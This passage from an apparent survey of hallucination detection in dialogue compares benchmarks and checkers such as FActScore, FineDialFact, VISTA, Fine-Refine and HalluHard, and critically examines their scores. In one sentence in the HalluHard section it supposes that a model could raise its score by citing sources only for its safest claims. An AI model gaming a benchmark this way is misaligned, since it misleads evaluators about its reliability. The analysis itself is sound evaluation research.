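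Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, avoid much of the problem by planting exactly one error in each text. They represent a statement as ⟨r; e₁, …, eₖ; a⟩, where r is a relation, each e is an entity and a holds details such as dates. The kind of error then depends on which part changed:

- **Entity:** the relation and details match the original, but an entity differs. If the original says that Hershey's headquarters are in Pennsylvania, the altered version might put them in Ohio.
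- **Relation:** the entities match, but the relation or a detail differs, as in a claim that Hershey's headquarters moved away from Pennsylvania.
- **Sentence:** nothing in the original corresponds to the statement, as when the text adds who founded the company.

The Hershey examples are invented. The dataset covers answers to questions and summaries of dialogues but not dialogue replies, so its detection scores are weak evidence about dialogue systems. The scheme would work for replies, though. Two native speakers per language agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 in English, 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi. Agreement would probably be lower on real replies, which can contain several errors at once. Inserting errors was less reliable than labelling them. Changes to relations often produced ungrammatical Turkish and Hindi, and the annotators rejected those texts.

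### Whether detectors transfer from one kind of error to another

Developers often have to train detectors on artificial errors. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) describes natural errors as more valuable but hard to collect in sufficient numbers, because even an early version of a well-designed system produces few. The value of a dataset of planted or prompted errors therefore depends on whether a detector trained on it can catch natural ones.

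Detectors transfer between sets of artificial errors. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) trained detectors on model-written errors in three dialogue datasets. The detectors' average F1 was between 0.92 and 0.96 on errors from the same generator, and only slightly lower on patterns they had not seen. HalluJudge correctly classified 82.6% of the replies in the dialogue part of HaluEval, compared with 76.3% for GPT-3.5. Neither result shows that a detector can catch natural errors.

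Das and colleagues gave their FADE detectors a harder test by running them on BEGIN, which consists of model replies, and on FaithDial. The table gives F1 scores for two versions of RoBERTa-large.

| Training data | BEGIN | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors from FADE (best result) | 55.1 | 71.4 |
| MNLI, a general entailment dataset | 61.1 | 81.6 |

A model trained without any planted dialogue errors did better on both datasets than the models of Das and colleagues, who nevertheless conclude that their models generalize well. Transfer in the other direction was worse. On 500 human-checked examples from the FADE study, models trained on MNLI, BEGIN and FaithDial scored between 12.5 and 22.1, while models trained on FADE scored above 90. Of these examples, 300 came from the planted sets and 200 from the study of GPT-2's replies. Each model has only one score for all 500, so it is unclear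 how well the FADE models did on GPT-2's own errors.

FaithDial training did not help much on DiaHalu either. A detector trained on it scored 42.4 on the general-knowledge conversations, where random guessing scored 42.3. (This result is doubtful, because the reported precision and recall would require more flagged conversations than the set contains.)

Two recent studies outside dialogue are more encouraging. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers and tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector caught all 20 hallucinations that annotators had found, though with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as about 85%. It also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without hallucinations, or roughly 250, so only about one in 14 of its warnings was correct.

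In *Lost in Speech* (2026), detectors trained on artificial errors in Russian and Kazakh did at least as well on real examples. The study also checked whether the detectors were reacting to machine-written style. One flagged 35% of truthful Russian articles in their original form, and all of them after a model had rewritten them without changing any facts. A second detector flagged 59% of the rewritten articles, compared with 89% of the artificial errors, so it was responding partly to content.

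The same check would suit HalluDial. If GPT-4 rewrote the accurate replies without changing their facts, HalluJudge could no longer use GPT-4's style to distinguish them from the errors it was prompted to write.

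## Checking each claim in a reply separately

Many of the datasets described so far give a whole reply one label, even when only part of it is wrong. Gupta and colleagues taught DialFact's annotators this rule with an example in which one speaker asks which three waterfalls make up Niagara Falls. The reply correctly names the Horseshoe Falls and the American Falls, but it calls the third "the Sommer Falls" when the evidence lists the Bridal Veil Falls. Annotators should label this reply Refuted, because the instructions require that label "if even a small part of the response is incorrect."

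If a checker gives each reply a single label, a reply with one wrong name out of three gets the same label as a reply with three invented names. If the checker judges each name separately, it labels two claims in the first reply Supported and one Refuted, so a developer can see how much of the reply is wrong and which name to fix.

The result depends on how the checker splits the reply. If it also lists the claim that Niagara consists of three waterfalls, three of the four claims are Supported.

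### How FActScore splits and scores a text

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the method that later dialogue studies adapted. They define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The automatic version works as follows:

1. A language model splits a text into atomic facts, guided by a few worked examples.
2. A search system looks for evidence about each fact in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
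3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the fact.

The score of a text y is

f(y) = (supported facts in y) / (all facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answered.

Min and colleagues first used human checkers, on biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into individual facts, then freelancers corrected the splits and checked each fact. ChatGPT's biographies, from early 2023, averaged 34.7 facts, 58.3% of which were supported. In 40% of its sentences, some facts were supported and others weren't, so even labeling each sentence separately would have been too coarse.

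The score is based on the assumptions that all facts matter equally, that the source does not conflict with itself, and that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact. Biographies roughly meet these conditions, but chat often does not. The score also doesn't measure what a reply leaves out. A reply that named only the Horseshoe Falls would score 100%, while a reply with two correct names and one invented one would score 67%.

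One mistake can also count several times. If the Niagara reply went on to call the Sommer Falls the smallest of the three, that claim would depend on the earlier error. Annotators in the FActScore study labelled such facts "irrelevant", and irrelevant facts lower the score just as unsupported ones do.

### Where splitting goes wrong

Researchers do not agree on what makes a claim atomic. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible, keep the original meaning, be verifiable and make sense without its context. These requirements can conflict. For example, the reply that George Harrison "was 25 years old" makes sense alone only if the splitter adds his name and the release of *Wonderwall Music*, which makes the claim less simple.

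Claims split from the same reply often overlap. The splitter used for FineDialFact divided a statement that Fred Schaus was the sports director of the Los Angeles Lakers into the claims that he was a sports director and that he was the sports director of the Lakers. If he was never a sports director, the score counts one error twice. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that many claims produced with FActScore's method build on one another in this way, which makes an error harder to locate. It also suggests that the worked examples in the prompt influence the split more than the instructions do.

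A splitter can also leave a statement with several parts whole. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checker tended to accept such statements when the evidence supported only some of the parts, which is the error splitting should prevent.

Splitting a reply too finely causes different problems. *WiCE* (2023) found over-splitting in 4 of the 30 examples it examined for errors. In one FineDialFact reply, a list of the BBC's regional channels was split into "claims" such as "BBC One Scotland", which is not a statement and so cannot be true or false. Splitting can also lose the connection between facts. For example, a reply might claim that Elvis Presley moved to Memphis because he was famous. Checked separately, both parts are true, but the whole claim is false because he moved there at 13, long before he was famous. *The Warrant Gap* (2026)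 cites earlier findings that aggressive splitting can remove context and add noise.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* points out that most methods either ignore ambiguity or assume that the splitter can always resolve it. If a conversation doesn't make clear which Paul a speaker means, a splitter that has to write a full name will guess, and the checker will then judge the guess.

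Splitting does not reliably improve the verdict on a whole text either. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checkers that judged each claim whole with checkers that split it first and accepted it only if every part passed. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and smaller checkers had mixed results. Because most claims contained two to four facts, splitting them took two to four times as much computation. *MiniCheck* advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. This advice suits anyone who needs only a yes or no, but a single verdict does not show a developer which part of a reply to correct.

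### FineDialFact's thousand claims

*FineDialFact* applies this kind of splitting to dialogue. Half of its 1,000 claims come from OpenDialKG and half from HybriDialogue, in which people look for information in text and tables. Chen and colleagues used Llama to split the replies. Two people graded 100 of the HybriDialogue splits as good (1), acceptable (0.5) or bad (0), with an average score of 0.88.

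Two annotators then chose relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim and gave a verdict, and a third chose between their verdicts if they disagreed. The first two agreed on about 78% of claims in both the HybriDialogue and OpenDialKG halves, with Cohen's kappas of 0.62 and 0.63 respectively. DialFact's alphas for whole turns were 0.58 and 0.68, so splitting replies into claims did not clearly improve agreement.

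Chen and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others. The table shows some of the results from their August 2025 preprint. F1 scores are averaged over the three verdicts, and the top row is derived from the mix of labels.

| Checker | HybriDialogue accuracy | HybriDialogue F1 | OpenDialKG accuracy | OpenDialKG F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer NEI | 52.8% | 0.23 | 51.6% | 0.23 |
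| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), direct answer | 45.2% | 0.41 | 52.0% | 0.51 |
| The same model, trained on GPT-4o's reasoning | 81.4% | 0.71 | 89.0% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answer | 75.6% | 0.70 | 86.8% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 74.4% | 0.69 | 85.0% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | 80.4% | 0.75 | 89.0% | 0.86 |

Chen and colleagues give the best F1 on HybriDialogue as 0.74 in the final version, published in May 2026, and 0.75 in the earlier one. They call the test still challenging in both. For comparison, if the third annotator sided with each of the other two equally often, each of those two matched the final verdict on about 89% of claims. GPT-4o matched that rate on OpenDialKG but was about nine points lower on HybriDialogue. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well have closed the gap.

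Even when a claim can hardly be split further, verdicts can differ over how exact a number has to be, so annotators need a rule for this. In one conversation, a reply gives the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000, and the evidence gives it as 80,698. The human verdict is Refuted. Alibaba's Qwen3 model also answered Refuted when it reasoned without examples, but with examples in its prompt it accepted 80,000 as a rounded figure, as many people would.

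### Five labels instead of three

FineDialFact, like DialFact, puts opinions and unsupported facts together under NEI. Lewis and colleagues separate them in VISTA, a checker for conversations in which each reply comes with a source text. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists the claims in a whole turn. It reads the earlier conversation so that it can replace pronouns with names, and it also lists whatever the speaker takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and another about what the speaker knew.
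2. The model compares each claim with the source text and a list of claims from earlier turns, then labels it verified or unverifiable.
3. The model sorts each unverifiable claim into one of four categories.
4. The program adds verified claims and opinions to the list for use in later turns.

The examples in this table come from the prompts.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The source or an earlier claim supports it | A museum's Big Science Park is outdoors, as the source describes |
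| Contradicted | The source conflicts with it | Big Science Park is indoors |
| Lacking evidence | It states a fact that the source does not settle | The Cleveland Guardians are Ohio's only baseball team, when the source mentions no others in the state |
| Out of scope | It is an opinion, a recommendation or a personal experience | The speaker's favorite painter is Claude Monet |
| Abstention | The speaker declines to answer or admits not knowing | The speaker does not know how many dog breeds there are |

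"Lacking evidence" and "contradicted" together correspond to hallucination in the usual sense. But facts and opinions are still hard to separate. One example in the prompt gives an out-of-scope label to the claim that most people prefer front-loading washing machines because they look more modern. A survey could test that claim, so "lacking evidence" would be a better label. A model that learns from this example may not count invented statistics about what people like as hallucinations.

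Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA's abstention label on 500 replies to single requests, half of them refusals. VISTA classified 90.6% of the replies correctly. It missed 19 refusals, seven of them because the splitter had left the refusal out. In one case, the user asked for the social media passwords of young people in London and the assistant declined. The splitter listed nine claims about the request, privacy and password recovery, but did not list the refusal itself.

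### VISTA against FActScore and a single prompt

Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with FActScore and with a single prompt that asks a model whether a reply contains anything unsupported. They ran all three methods with eight language models on samples from four datasets. For VISTA and FActScore, a turn counted as unverifiable if it contained at least one unverified claim. The table shows how often each method matched the dataset's original label, averaged over the eight models.

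| Dataset | VISTA | FActScore | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 61.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |
| BEGIN | 79.9% | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| FaithDial | 75.2% | 58.5% | 55.1% |
| FADE | 64.5% | 55.5% | 54.7% |

VISTA had the best average on every dataset, but its lead varied. With GPT-5, it beat FActScore by 16 points on BEGIN (87.2% to 71.0%) and by only one on AIS (60.2% to 59.2%). With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the single prompt did slightly better than VISTA on BEGIN and FaithDial. According to the paper's main text, all the differences are statistically significant, but in its appendix, nine of VISTA's 64 comparisons with the other two methods are not.

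Splitting alone cannot explain VISTA's lead, because FActScore splits replies too. Across the four datasets, FActScore averaged 57.6% and the single prompt 57.1%, which fits *MiniCheck*'s finding that splitting brings no consistent gain. The comparison was also fair to FActScore. Lewis and colleagues removed its original first step, dividing the text into sentences, because that step lowered accuracy on conversations, by over 11 points in some tests.

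Tests with parts of VISTA removed give a better explanation. With the DeepSeek-V3 model on FaithDial, VISTA's accuracy was 81.7%. It fell to 77.2% when the splitter could not see the earlier conversation, and to 70.2% without the worked examples in the prompts. Removing the list of earlier claims made no difference here, though it did in a separate test on contradictions between turns. FActScore's accuracy with the same model was 63.8%. The examples, which mattered most, call the speakers "wizard" and "apprentice", as FaithDial's source dataset does. Some of VISTA's advantage may therefore come from showing the model how these datasets treat opinions and small talk, and that advantage could shrink on other kinds of conversation.

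### Relabelling 227 turns

Agreement with the original labels is a good measure of a checker only if those labels are right. To check the labels, Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students review the 227 turns mentioned earlier, which came from 140 conversations in the four datasets. DeepSeek listed the claims in each turn, and the students corrected the list and gave each claim one of VISTA's five labels. They settled disagreements by majority vote or discussion.

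| Label | Claims | Share of 888 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 418 | 47.1% |
| Out of scope | 227 | 25.6% |
| Lacking evidence | 213 | 24.0% |
| Abstention | 22 | 2.5% |
| Contradicted | 8 | 0.9% |

These shares are calculated from the paper's counts and differ slightly from the percentages it prints, such as 45.7% for verified claims. The researchers picked 40 of the conversations because VISTA had predicted an abstention or a contradiction in them, so the shares are not natural rates. Even so, the students found only eight contradicted claims. As in BEGIN, replies went beyond their source far more often than they contradicted it.

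Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.832, well above the agreement in DialFact. The students had an easier task in one respect, since they compared each claim with one supplied document instead of searching Wikipedia. Alpha also covers only claims that more than one student listed in nearly the same words. Lewis and colleagues conclude that splitting turns into claims improves agreement, but a direct test would need a second group to judge the same turns without splitting them.

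In 52 of the 60 turns where the students disagreed with the original verdict (26.4% of the total), the original label was the more lenient:

- In 34 turns, the students found an unsupported or contradicted fact.
- In 18 turns, they found only opinions or expressions of uncertainty.

Six of the other eight turns made sense only with the earlier conversation, and two contained garbled text. So the clearest evidence of missed hallucinations comes from 34 of the 227 turns, or 15%. The 18 turns with opinions reflect different rules more than mistakes, because an opinion is not an unsupported fact.

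For example, in one of the turns the students saw, an apprentice who works as an accountant asks what the wizard does. The wizard answers that they are an engineer but know some accounting, "like how modern accounting was established in 1494." DeepSeek split the reply into three claims: the wizard is an engineer, the wizard knows some accounting, and modern accounting dates from 1494. The source could support only the last claim, the reply's one encyclopedic fact, and it does confirm the date. Under VISTA's rule, the whole turn is still unverifiable because of the other two claims.

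Lewis and colleagues caution that the method may have made the students stricter. Splitting a reply into claims may encourage people to read more carefully, and the students' instructions also differed from those of the original annotators. Annotators are also more likely to reject a turn by mistake when it contains several claims, because a turn fails if any of its claims does. The average turn contained 3.9 claims. If annotators wrongly rejected 3% of supported claims, and these errors were independent, they would wrongly reject about 11% of fully supported turns of that length. The relabelling is therefore good evidence that the older datasets missed some unsupported facts, but weaker evidence of how many they missed.

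VISTA matched the new labels better than the old ones. With GPT-5 or DeepSeek, it gave the right verdict for 92.5% of the turns. But always answering "unverifiable" would have scored 83.3%, because the students had found something unverifiable in that share of the turns. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored lower, at 79.7%.

The results for single claims are more informative. GPT-5 chose the correct label out of five for 81.5% of claims, whereas always answering "verified" would have scored 47.1%. Its most serious errors were labelling as verified 41 of the 213 claims that lacked evidence. The smaller Llama, with eight billion parameters, did so for 109. GPT-5 also labelled 28 claims as contradicted, but the students agreed on only six of these, so its contradiction label is an unreliable measure of how often replies contradict their source.

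### Repairing a reply one claim at a time

Verdicts on separate claims can also tell a model what to change. Chen, Gan and Purver (2026), in *Fine-Refine*, who also worked on FineDialFact, have a model correct its own replies in this way:

1. The model splits its reply into atomic claims, 8.2 on average.
2. For each claim, a search system finds four Wikipedia passages, and the model chooses Supported, Refuted or NEI.
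3. A second, older model, GPT-2, scores how fluent each claim is.
4. The first model rewrites the reply with the claims, verdicts and fluency scores in its prompt.
5. The process repeats until the model has rewritten the reply three times.

The main measure is the share of Supported claims among those labeled Supported or Refuted. A second measure is the share of all claims labeled NEI. The table shows both for three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

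| Model and conversations | Supported, before | Supported, after | NEI, before | NEI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, HybriDialogue | 73.2% | 80.9% | 54.3% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1, HybriDialogue | 79.7% | 85.9% | 50.6% | 41.6% |
| Mistral, HybriDialogue | 77.4% | 80.6% | 50.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3, OpenDialKG | 84.2% | 87.9% | 59.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1, OpenDialKG | 85.0% | 88.8% | 46.3% | 36.5% |
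| Mistral, OpenDialKG | 86.8% | 86.8% | 49.6% | 46.5% |

Qwen3 had the largest gain, 7.6 points on HybriDialogue, but the main measure leaves out about half of the claims. With all claims included, the Supported share rose from roughly 33% to 42%. The method left the other 58% unconfirmed, but not all of these are hallucinations, since some are harmless opinions and others may be facts that the search failed to find.

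The benefit seems to come from judging claims separately. Chen and colleagues also tested Self-Refine, an earlier method in which a model criticizes and rewrites whole replies. They gave it the same passages and checker, but it raised Qwen3's score by only 2.4 points and increased the share of NEI claims to 62%. Most of Fine-Refine's gain came in the first round, which raised Qwen3's score from 73.2% to 79.4%. The final scores come from an automatic checker that also splits replies and searches Wikipedia, so they may partly reflect how well replies suit that kind of checker.

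The fluency scores contributed little. In a one-round test, Qwen3 did as well without them (79.4% both ways). This is unsurprising, because Fine-Refine scales the scores within each reply:

fluency = 1 − (q − lowest q) / (highest q − lowest q)

Here q is GPT-2's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the wording a lower probability. The full formula also adds a tiny number to avoid division by zero. The least fluent claim in a reply always gets 0, even if it reads well.

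In one conversation, a user learned that the decans are 36 groups of stars in ancient Egyptian astronomy and asked how many signs there are. Qwen3 replied that there are "36 signs in the decan, each representing a group of stars." The checker rejected the claim that the decan has 36 signs but accepted the claim that each represents a group of stars. The revised reply gives 36 decans, each representing a group of stars, and both claims passed. Another language model scored the revised reply 2.02 for naturalness, down from 2.56 for the original. Average losses were much smaller, with Qwen3's naturalness on HybriDialogue, for example, falling from 2.93 to 2.84.

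### How the label schemes compare

The same reply can pass under one labelling scheme and fail under another. The wizard's reply about accounting would probably be Supported in DialFact, despite the personal remarks. It would fail the AIS test, because the source does not support the remark about being an engineer. FADE covers only wrong names, so it would flag no error. VISTA would label one claim as verified and two as out of scope.

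The table shows roughly how the labels correspond, using the revised version of BEGIN. It omits DiaHalu's categories for irrelevance, over-reliance and reasoning errors because they have no direct equivalent in the other schemes.

| Scheme | What gets a label | Supported fact | Fact that conflicts with the evidence | Fact the evidence does not settle | Opinion or personal remark | "I don't know" |
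|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialFact | Whole turn | Supported | Refuted | NEI, verifiable | NEI, not verifiable | NEI, not verifiable |
| BEGIN | Whole reply | Fully attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable or generic | Generic |
| AIS | Whole reply | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | No separate label |
| FADE | Names in a reply | No error | Intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on where the wrong name came from | Usually extrinsic, if a name is wrong | Not counted | Not counted |
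| DiaHalu | Whole conversation | No error | Non-factual or incoherence | Non-factual, if false | No category | No category |
| VISTA | Each claim | Verified | Contradicted | Lacking evidence | Out of scope | Abstention |

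## What checking one turn at a time misses

Most of the datasets described so far treat each reply as a separate item to check against evidence. Some problems appear only when a checker also compares the reply with the rest of the conversation. Suppose a system is chatting about Hershey (all of these replies are invented):

- The system says it has never tried Hershey's chocolate, and two turns later says it eats a bar every day. No encyclopedia can settle either remark, so a checker that reads them separately has no reason to object.
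- The system gives the founding year as 1904 instead of 1894. When the user later asks how old the company is, it counts from 1904. A checker with good evidence would catch both errors, but its verdicts would not show that one led to the other.
- The source for one turn gives the founding year as 1894. The system repeats the year later, when its source covers only the headquarters. A checker that reads only the current source would call the year unsupported.

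DialFact supplies the earlier turns mainly as context for the last one, while DiaHalu does count contradictions between turns.

### Contradictions between turns

Lewis and colleagues tested how well VISTA, their claim-by-claim checker, finds contradictions in 500 conversations from RGM-Contradictions, a dataset by Sato and colleagues (2024). In half of these conversations, a model's turn contradicts something the model said earlier. The conversations have no source texts, so a checker can only check a turn against the earlier ones.

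By default, VISTA judges each claim using only its list of claims from earlier turns and the source text, if there is one. Lewis and colleagues compared this with a version that also reads the full conversation, and with prompting a model once for a direct verdict. The table gives F1 scores for contradictions. Flagging every conversation would score 66.7.

| Model | VISTA, default | VISTA with the full conversation | The same, without the claim list | Single prompt |
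|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

With the default version, GPT-5 found 38 of the 250 contradictions. With the full conversation, it found 216, but its false alarms rose from 17 to 36.

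Lewis and colleagues explain the difference with an example. One claim is that the assistant's brother lives out of town, and a later one is that the assistant's brother lives in the city. Taken separately, the claims do not conflict, because the assistant could have two brothers, but anyone who reads the conversation can tell that both are about the same brother. Splitting the turns into claims removed the context that revealed the contradiction.

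With GPT-5, the single prompt did slightly better than VISTA, so a strong model that can read the whole conversation may not need a list of the claims. The list helped weaker models more. DeepSeek's score fell by almost 23 points without it. Llama's score of 67.0 with the single prompt overstates its performance, because it called nearly everything a contradiction and was right only 53.4% of the time.

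These scores would be lower in ordinary use, where contradictions are much rarer. When given the full conversation, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 14% of the conversations that had no contradictions. If only one reply in 50 contradicted an earlier one, and the error rates stayed the same, about one in nine of its warnings would be correct.

### Claims that only an earlier turn supports

Removing VISTA's list of earlier claims hardly mattered on FaithDial, where accuracy with DeepSeek was 81.70% with the list and 81.74% without it.

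The list did help with individual replies. In one FaithDial conversation, an apprentice asks whether the wizard likes Elvis, and the wizard answers that everyone called him the king of rock and roll. In a later turn, the wizard compares this title with Michael Jackson's, the king of pop. The source for that turn is about Jackson and confirms only his title. VISTA accepted the claim about Elvis because it was already on the list, but labelled it as lacking evidence when run without the list.

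Such cases are rare in FaithDial, where most replies are based on the document supplied for that turn. The labels may also hide some of the benefit of reading the conversation. Lewis and colleagues point out that annotators for datasets of this kind had to check claims against the document alone, so they often rejected turns that the conversation would have clarified.

In one example, the wizard introduces the Chainsmokers and then says that "the EDM-pop duo" had its breakthrough in 2014 with the song "#Selfie". The document confirms this, but the original label is unverifiable, probably because the reply does not name the duo. A checker that used the conversation to identify the duo would be marked wrong even though its answer was correct. The near-identical scores therefore show that FaithDial seldom tests a checker's memory, which may still be useful.

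Memory also creates a risk, because VISTA treats the claims on its list as evidence. If it wrongly accepts an invented founding year, it can accept the same year again later because the year is already on the list. Even GPT-5 labelled some unsupported claims as verified. The list also includes opinions and personal remarks, which VISTA needs to detect when a speaker contradicts an earlier statement. But a remark on the list is evidence only that someone said it, however often it is repeated.

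### HalluHard's three-turn conversations

A dialogue system can also treat its own mistakes as evidence, because its earlier replies become part of its input. Researchers often call the result snowballing. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested for it with conversations of three turns that begin from 950 questions:

- 250 legal questions, most of them from an earlier study of legal research tools and 50 modelled on past bar exams.
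- 250 research questions, based on the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations and half had over 1,000.
- 250 medical questions, based on published guidelines.
- 200 programming questions, in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

After each of the first two answers, a language model playing the user reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. The model under test then answers with the whole conversation in its input. Except in programming, each question comes with an instruction to cite a source for factual claims. The test supplies no document, so it measures whether a model can find or remember a source that supports what it writes.

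An automatic judge then checks the answers:

1. A language model lists the claims in the answer that come with a citation.
2. For each claim, a planning model searches the web up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence.
3. A program downloads the most useful pages and PDFs in full and keeps the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

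Reading the full source matters because a citation can be real and still not support the claim. In one example, a model cited the paper on the SimpleQA test to support the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but the test requires answers that do not change over time.

SAFE, an earlier checker, reads only the short extracts that a search engine returns. It rejected a claim about particle physics because the extracts lacked the relevant detail, which HalluHard's judge found in the full article.

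For programming, the judge instead looks for packages, installation commands and functions that do not exist, and one such error fails the whole answer.

### How often the citations failed

To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations from each of the legal, research and medical sets and judged five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming conversations. These are some of the results, as percentages of claims, or of answers for programming:

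| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |

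Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. It helped most with research and medical questions. GPT-5.2's rate for law and Opus's for programming were slightly higher with search, but differences that small could be chance.

These percentages do not measure how often the models make false statements, because a true claim fails if the model cites the wrong paper or if the source supports only part of the claim. Uncited claims do not count, so a model could improve its score by citing sources only for its safest claims. The models all date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

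For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference was wrong and how often the source did not support the content. They conclude that unsupported content is far more common. But their figures for unsupported content seem to include nearly all of the wrong references, because the judge is instructed to mark the content as unsupported whenever the reference is wrong. The printed instructions are for legal questions, but those for research questions are similar. The last column of this table subtracts the wrong references, which gives a rough figure for claims that cite a real source but misreport it.

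| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported content | Real source, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 23% |

Fan and colleagues' conclusion holds after the subtraction. Web search removed most of the wrong references for both models. It also made Opus much better at reporting what a real source contains. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from about 74% to 24% for Opus, but only from about 64% to 48% for GPT-5.2.

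The models' choice of sources may explain part of this gap. Opus cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can easily get the details wrong, even if it cites the correct paper.

### How far to trust the judge

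Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. The automatic judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. With so few claims, the 87.9% figure could be off by about six percentage points.

Fan and colleagues also had a person review 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the decisions on references and 86% of those on content. Seeing the judge's decision first may have made the reviewer more likely to agree.

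Most disagreements over content were about how strict to be. In one case, an answer cited a psychology book for the advice that teachers should ask guiding questions when students struggle, and gave sample questions about physics. The judge rejected the claim because those questions are not in the book. The human verdict was to accept it, and a rival automatic judge also accepted it, treating the questions as illustrations. In other cases the judge was too lenient. The judge could also be strict about references, and rejected one because the article ended on page 645, not 644.

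The judge disagrees with people on about one in eight content decisions. It is accurate enough to show that search roughly halved Opus's hallucination rate, but less suited to ranking models a few points apart, such as Opus and Gemini 3 Pro without search.

### Whether errors increase with each turn

In the legal, research and medical conversations, models generally hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that the models build on their own earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues (2025) call self-conditioning. As evidence, Fan and colleagues counted how many wrong references from first answers to research questions came up again later.

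| Model | Wrong references in first answers | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

The repeats show that errors carry over, but across the seven models, only 137 of 1,860 wrong references reappeared, or about 7%. The count also lacks a comparison with correct references. If a model repeats 20% of all its references, repeating 20% of the wrong ones shows only that it often reuses sources. The count would also miss harm that an early error could do without reappearing as a citation, for example if a model misstates a legal rule and then applies it to a new case.

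In programming, the error rate fell with each turn. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations start with a broad request, such as building a program, and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. This is plausible, but it weakens their explanation for the other subjects, because if a change in the questions can lower the error rate in programming, it could also raise the rate in law or medicine.

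The follow-up questions probably got harder in those subjects. For legal questions, the model playing the user is instructed to be "specific and focused", and specific questions tend to require obscure facts. In a separate test with single questions, Fan and colleagues found that models did worse on little-known artworks and papers than on invented ones. The models often answered that they didn't know an invented item but guessed about a real one.

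The questions also depend on the earlier answers. If a model makes up a court case in its first answer, the simulated user may well ask for more details about it. The next question would then be impossible to answer properly, even if the model never relied on its earlier error. HalluHard cannot separate these effects, because the third question always differs from the first.

### The same question with and without a conversation

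A fairer test asks exactly the same question twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, did this with 801 questions about finance, law and medicine. (They are a different group from those behind FineDialFact and DiaHalu.) One to four other questions lead up to each final question. For example, a user might ask what a mutual fund is, then how funds charge fees, and finally which rules limit those fees. (This example is invented.)

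Every model gets the same lead-in questions, which people reviewed and rewrote, and writes its own answers. Its mistakes therefore stay in the conversation.

Only the final answer counts towards the score. One model splits it into statements, and another compares these with a reference answer based on reliable sources. The main scores are:

- Factual F1, which combines the share of the model's statements that the reference answer supports with the share of the reference's facts that the model's answer covers.
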